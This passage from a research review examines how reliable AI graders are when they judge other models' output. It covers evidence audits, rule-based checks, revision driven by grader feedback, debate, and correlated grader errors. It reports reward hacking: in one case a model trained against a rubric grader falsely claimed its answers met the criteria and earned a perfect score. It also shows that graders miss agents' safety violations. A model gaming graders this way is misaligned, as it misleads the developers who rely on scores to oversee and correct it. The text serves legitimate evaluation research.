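A grader can also cite evidence that it never collected. A program can catch this if the grader has to attach the evidence to its verdict. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an evidence audit in grading web applications built by coding agents. The benchmark has 100 problems and 2,596 criteria. A GPT-5.5 grader operates each application in a browser and marks every criterion pass or fail, with a reason and links to evidence such as screenshots, recorded interactions or saved files.

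The audit program then checks that the grader has covered every criterion and that the linked evidence exists and is of an allowed type. A claim about how the application behaves needs evidence from running it. Source code is enough only for criteria the researchers marked in advance as checkable from code.

One application in the benchmark was a financial dashboard that turned a negative transfer into a positive one and continued to the confirmation page. A grader that only read the code might assume that the dashboard rejected invalid amounts. The audit requires the grader to try a transfer and record what happened.

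If evidence is missing or of the wrong type, the grader gets up to three more rounds to collect it. It can change its verdict only based on new evidence. Any criterion that still lacks valid evidence after those rounds scores zero. This stops unsupported passes from counting but doesn't affect unsupported fails, which already scored zero.

The audit doesn't check whether the evidence supports the verdict. A grader could attach a screenshot of the faulty transfer, mark the transfer a success and satisfy every rule. The audit can therefore catch a grader that never inspected the evidence, but not one that inspected it and then disregarded it, which limits its value against over-trust.

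After the audit, the grader agreed with human evaluators on 83.5% of 726 criteria, with a kappa of 0.651. These results reflect the browser, the instructions and the grader as well as the audit, so they don't show how much the audit contributed.

### Letting a program decide

A program can go further and settle some points itself. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps three separate records of each agent run: the agent's messages and tool calls, logs of every request received by the services it used, such as an email or calendar server, and a snapshot of the files and other results when the run ends. The software collects these records outside the agent's view, so an agent's false claim that it sent an email can't alter the email server's log.

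For 86 of the 300 tasks, the researchers wrote a total of 125 rules about forbidden actions, such as emailing someone the task didn't authorise or closing a support ticket before solving the problem. A program, with no input from an AI grader, compares the rules with the tool calls and service logs. A single match reduces the score for the whole run to zero.

Ye and colleagues compared this system with Gemini 3 Flash working alone. Gemini received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program, so it could read the rules. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from technical errors. When Ye and colleagues added nine more agent models, Gemini missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39%.

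Gemini missed the same 12 violations even when the researchers gave it the complete service logs. It also missed one more recovery failure and raised 2 false alarms on 50 clean runs. The program's advantage therefore came from applying the rules rather than from access to the logs. Gemini had the relevant records but still didn't apply the rules reliably, and in some cases it explained away the agent's action.

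Two people then reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which method had flagged them. They agreed with the program on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 recovery failures, so it is unlikely that the program was just too strict. But the comparison starts from violations the program had found, so it can't show how many both methods missed. Among 50 control cases both methods had called clean, the reviewers disagreed on 2.

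Rules work only when someone can write them in advance, so Ye and colleagues use an AI grader for open-ended criteria such as the quality of a report. Its scores exactly matched human reviewers' scores on 95% of 300 sampled items. Dividing the work between rules and an AI grader also leaves the grader with fewer of the checks it tends to get wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tested a less rigid program. It links each claim in an answer to the source sentences that support or contradict it, using a small model that judges only whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model given the source, and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer instead of 7.5. It failed on summaries because it treated paraphrases as unsupported, flagging 92% of the correct summaries as well as 96% of the invented ones.

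The researchers wrote out the program's links as text and gave them to a language model. The model found 97.9% of the errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the ordinary source. As with the service logs, the model had the material but didn't use it as the program would have.

### Comparison with the clinical trials

Some of these results resemble those from medicine. Residents who reviewed a heart examination from memory corrected few errors. Similarly, graders did no better when they restated a source they hadn't seen or checked an answer only against itself. Cardiology residents who could look at an ECG again also needed a list of features to look for. Zou and colleagues' method uses the candidates' claims as such a list.

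In both medical diagnosis and model grading, how much a list helps depends on what is in it. Lists of diagnoses measurably helped students only when they included the right disease, and model graders did better with the task's requirements than with a long list of defect types.

The SLOW reminder had no measurable effect on doctors, but a one-line reminder prevented most of the harmful flips in Sonnet 4.6. One reason may be that the line named the exact threat, whereas SLOW users had to work out for themselves which bias might be affecting them. A fairer clinical comparison would warn doctors that the diagnosis in a referral letter might be wrong.

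Models may also give unusual weight to instructions in the system prompt, where the false note had its greatest effect too. If so, the reminder may have worked as a competing instruction, without making the grader rely more on the evidence. The drop in helpful flips fits this explanation, since a grader that weighed the evidence better should still have accepted most of the true notes.

The clinical trials also relied on doctors to carry out the remedy, whereas a grading system can enforce one by rejecting any verdict without a screenshot or by taking a decision away from the grader. These checks work even if the grader ignores its instructions, but someone has to decide beforehand what evidence each verdict requires.

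## What happens when other systems act on the verdicts

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong verdict changed only a score. In practice, a verdict often decides what happens next. A system rewrites its answer because a grader objected, a training run makes high-scoring answers more likely, or a developer releases work because it passed. A grading mistake then changes the work itself, and the next step builds on the damaged version.

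A simple release rule can multiply a grader's mistakes. Suppose 20% of a coding agent's patches work, and a grader passes 90% of the working patches and 20% of the broken ones. If the agent submits one patch per task, 18% of tasks end with the release of a working patch and 16% with the release of a broken one. If the agent instead submits new patches until one passes, every task ends with a release, and 47% of tasks end with a broken one (0.16/(0.18 + 0.16)). The grader's balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases, but retries give it more chances to pass a broken patch.

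### Revision on a grader's feedback

Besides their paired experiments, Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers in response to a grader's complaints. They scored the revisions with a program or an answer key rather than a second AI grader, which might have shared the first one's mistakes and counted bad revisions as improvements.

The largest test used 1,080 responses to IFEval instructions, with 1,664 checkable requirements. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote the responses, and each revised its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them. In the blind condition, it saw only the response, without the instruction or a list of possible requirements, so it had less information than most graders have in practice. The revising model still had the instruction.

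| Feedback | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: answers right | Arithmetic: solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind grader | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed grader | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The scoring program produced the perfect report. For the instructions task, it listed the requirements the response had failed, and for the other two tasks it indicated only that the answer was wrong.

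On instructions, models given the blind grader's feedback fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 they had already met. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. With blind feedback, the models fixed about a third of the unmet requirements and broke about a quarter of the met ones, which were five times as common. At these rates, blind feedback would have done worse than simply telling the models to revise even if the initial responses had been worse, because it led to fewer fixes and more breaks.

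The grader had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 requirements that the models broke. The models broke the other 146, which the grader hadn't mentioned, while editing something else. The grader's error rate can therefore understate the damage done by false complaints.

In a more realistic variant, Kumar and colleagues showed the grader the user's request but hid the requirements on format, length and keywords, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. On 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell by 8.0 points, compared with 12.0 when the grader saw only the response. The share fell by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repeat runs, which makes a chance result unlikely, although the researchers ran this variant after their planned experiments.

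Over three rounds on the same 300 responses, blind feedback reduced the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Most of the loss came in the first round. In a separate run, acting only on the grader's most severe complaint reduced the one-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

The other two tasks give weaker evidence against blind feedback. In the question task, the grader saw the question and answer but not the background text. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.0), but it also fell by 3.0 points when the model was only told to revise, so the loss may come from revising at all. In the arithmetic task, the grader saw the worked solution but not the problem. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, and the 95% interval included zero.

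Being told to revise did far more harm on arithmetic, where the model turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work by rereading an instruction, whereas telling it to revise a finished calculation only encourages it to change a right answer. The design also contributed, because the models revised every solution when told to revise, but a grader that found no defect left the solution alone.

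Having the evidence didn't guarantee useful feedback either. On the 300 responses, the informed Gemini grader's written comments raised the share of requirements met by 5.9 points, the same gain as from a bare instruction to revise. The grader had wrongly complained about 52% of the requirements that the responses met. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, and blind feedback again lowered them on all three. The harm from blind feedback was more consistent across the two model families than the benefit from informed feedback.

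### Training on a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning uses a grader's verdicts on a much larger scale. A grader that rewards detail without checking it will teach the model to add detail, true or not. The score then keeps rising after the quality it should measure has stopped improving, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as a sum:

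$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

When a model is trained on a grader's scores, noise in the scores tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't. The model earns the same reward for a point gained from the grader's bias as for a point gained from quality, and padding an answer with plausible detail is often easier than making it more accurate. In these terms, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias in the scores while true quality stays level or falls.

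*RubricArmor* (2026) reports an early measurement by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a "gold" reward model that stood in for the real objective. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in general terms. Early training improves both the answers and the score, but later training exploits the reward model's weaknesses, producing, for example, repetitive or overcautious answers.

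Newer experiments use AI graders that follow written criteria, and compare them with stronger graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and the stronger one rejects. It argues that a fixed bias can't make one grader's scores rise while the other's fall, because it shifts a whole curve by a constant. That is true of a grader that always scores half a point too high, but a fixed bias toward length inflates scores more as answers grow longer. The two curves can therefore also separate because of the stronger grader's own biases.

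Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

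With the weaker grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. On HealthBench, which the researchers hadn't used in training, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

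The wrong credits resemble some of the failures in single verdicts. In 36% of cases, the grader gave credit after finding only some of the things the criterion required. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point or a mention of the general topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind these categories, so they are one model's reading of other models' errors.

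Training with the stronger grader didn't fix criteria that rewarded the wrong things. On medical questions, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

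Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the criteria, which gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. A model can score well on such a list by including more claims, and the model's answers did grow longer and include more incorrect claims. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. The reference models may also have penalized length itself, though that wouldn't explain the increase in incorrect claims.

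*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more blatant case from research at Meta. One model learned to state that its answers met the criteria. Asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it replied that the derivation was complete, that each section was clearly labelled and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long. Qwen3-32B, the grader used in training, gave this a perfect score of 1.000. It gave 0.648 to another model's answer, which included actual formulas.

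A keyword search found such language in 75% of the first model's answers after 600 training steps. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark those answers again, but told it not to give credit for claims of correctness alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The grader had the whole answer both times and could have checked for the derivation, so it had failed to inspect the evidence or to use it.

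The second model trained with the same grader, but only 1.7% of its answers contained such language, and regrading barely changed its score. Before reinforcement learning, the first model had learned to copy answers from a score-maximising teacher model, and some of those answers may have contained similar claims. The second had instead learned to match a teacher's word-by-word predictions on drafts it had written itself. A grader's weakness seems to do more damage when the model has already learned the behaviour that exploits it.

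The same weakness appears in a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite. In that paper, models fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. These are all research runs, so we can't tell from them how often the problem occurs in the training of commercial models.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because an answer key can replace the stronger grader. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The grader, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and it became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The model's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not have seen the decline.

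### Debate and critique

One proposed defence is to have other models help the grader. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers. A judge, who may be less capable than either, picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims. In critique, a model only points out flaws in an answer. Researchers often compare both methods with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

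*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, whose results depended on whether the judge could read the underlying text. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate led to better verdicts than consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic the same year and found smaller gains over consultancy.

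The information limit helps explain the difference. A debater who quotes a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence. If the judge already has the passage, the debaters can only point to it, which helps only if the judge then reads it.

Elasky and colleagues tested this second situation with five pairs of models, on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and defended it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy the stronger model argued alone, while in debate a critic running on the same model also agreed or disagreed with the answer. The table gives the change in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers) and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the arguments.

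| Debater and judge | Task | Change from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

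Debate helped the three judges that kept checking for themselves, mostly by making them reject more wrong answers. A simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. The other two judges checked less after a critic had spoken. Similarly, Setia and colleagues' graders made fewer tool calls when they also had the agent's log.

In those two pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks the critic's claims. The same two pairs lacked both, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and it covered only five pairs. The whole benefit came from the critic's first statement, which favours asking for a single critique, since that takes less compute than further rounds.

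*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

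Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. With no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.068). Comparing these changes favors the human judges, who started below 50% and had far more room to improve. Even after the debate, they were much less accurate than either model. Carro and colleagues have better support for their warning that debate can't be relied on to improve an AI judge.

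Debate may matter more during training. In a second version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding it as critic whenever the grader rejected a solution. The grader's accuracy held up for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on solving problems, so slower training may account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

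The critic could exploit the grader too. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the grader favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, which also cut some useful explanation. Debate therefore doesn't remove the grader's preference for surface cues, and a critic can learn to exploit it as easily as a solver can.

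### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments count a verdict as correct if the judge rejects a wrong answer, whatever its reason. That is enough for a benchmark score but not for revision, where a model given the wrong reason may change something that was right. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of five datasets by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), can be used to test the reason too. It contains long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions or sentences were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, described the error.

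A model first decides whether a solution is correct or flawed, and then names the error. On difficult medical questions, the best model scored an F1 of 0.94 at classifying solutions and identified the actual error in 80% of the flawed ones. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.80 and 69%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o classified the science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini and was worse than both at naming the errors.

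The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the flaw only 40% of the time. A human expert agreed with the reference explanation in just 26% of cases, so part of the difficulty is probably deciding which flaw is the main one. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, but the method will remain useful after those results are outdated because it can show whether a critic that wins a debate has found the real mistake.

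### Graders that make the same mistakes

Another common safeguard is a second grader. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of defects, and a developer rejects any work that either of them flags. A defect gets through only if both miss it. If $m$ is the share each grader misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability of that is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m) = 0.04 + 0.16\rho.$$

If two graders each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, both will miss the same defect 4% of the time. That rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if their misses are identical, because the second grader then catches no additional defects.

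Measured correlations are well above zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For a panel of $k$ graders with average correlation $\bar\rho$, the number of independent graders that would provide as much information is about

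$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more graders with the same correlation would never raise that figure above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. The correct labels were the majority choices of 100 people, who disagreed on some items, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

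*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same problem in a system for labelling products in online shops, where 21 grader configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for graders from the same model family and 0.34 for graders from different families. If missed defects were correlated to the same degree, two graders that each miss 20% of defects would both miss about 12.5% if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different families. Choosing a different family therefore helps, but two independent graders would both miss only 4%.

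The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, unlike Kohli's, so a panel with correlated errors can still be useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI graders favour models similar to themselves. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict doesn't avoid shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, across 15 open models, errors were at least as correlated among detectors that read internal activity as among written verdicts.

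Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. If two graders both accept a claim and its opposite, they share at least one error. This test can't detect a shared error when both graders accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

Graders that lack the same evidence will share errors even if they run on different models. If two graders can't query the airline's database, neither can tell a real booking from a false announcement of one, so their agreement is not evidence that the reservation exists. Setia and colleagues avoided this by pairing a grader that saw only the logs with one that saw only the computer, because each could see some damage that the other could not.
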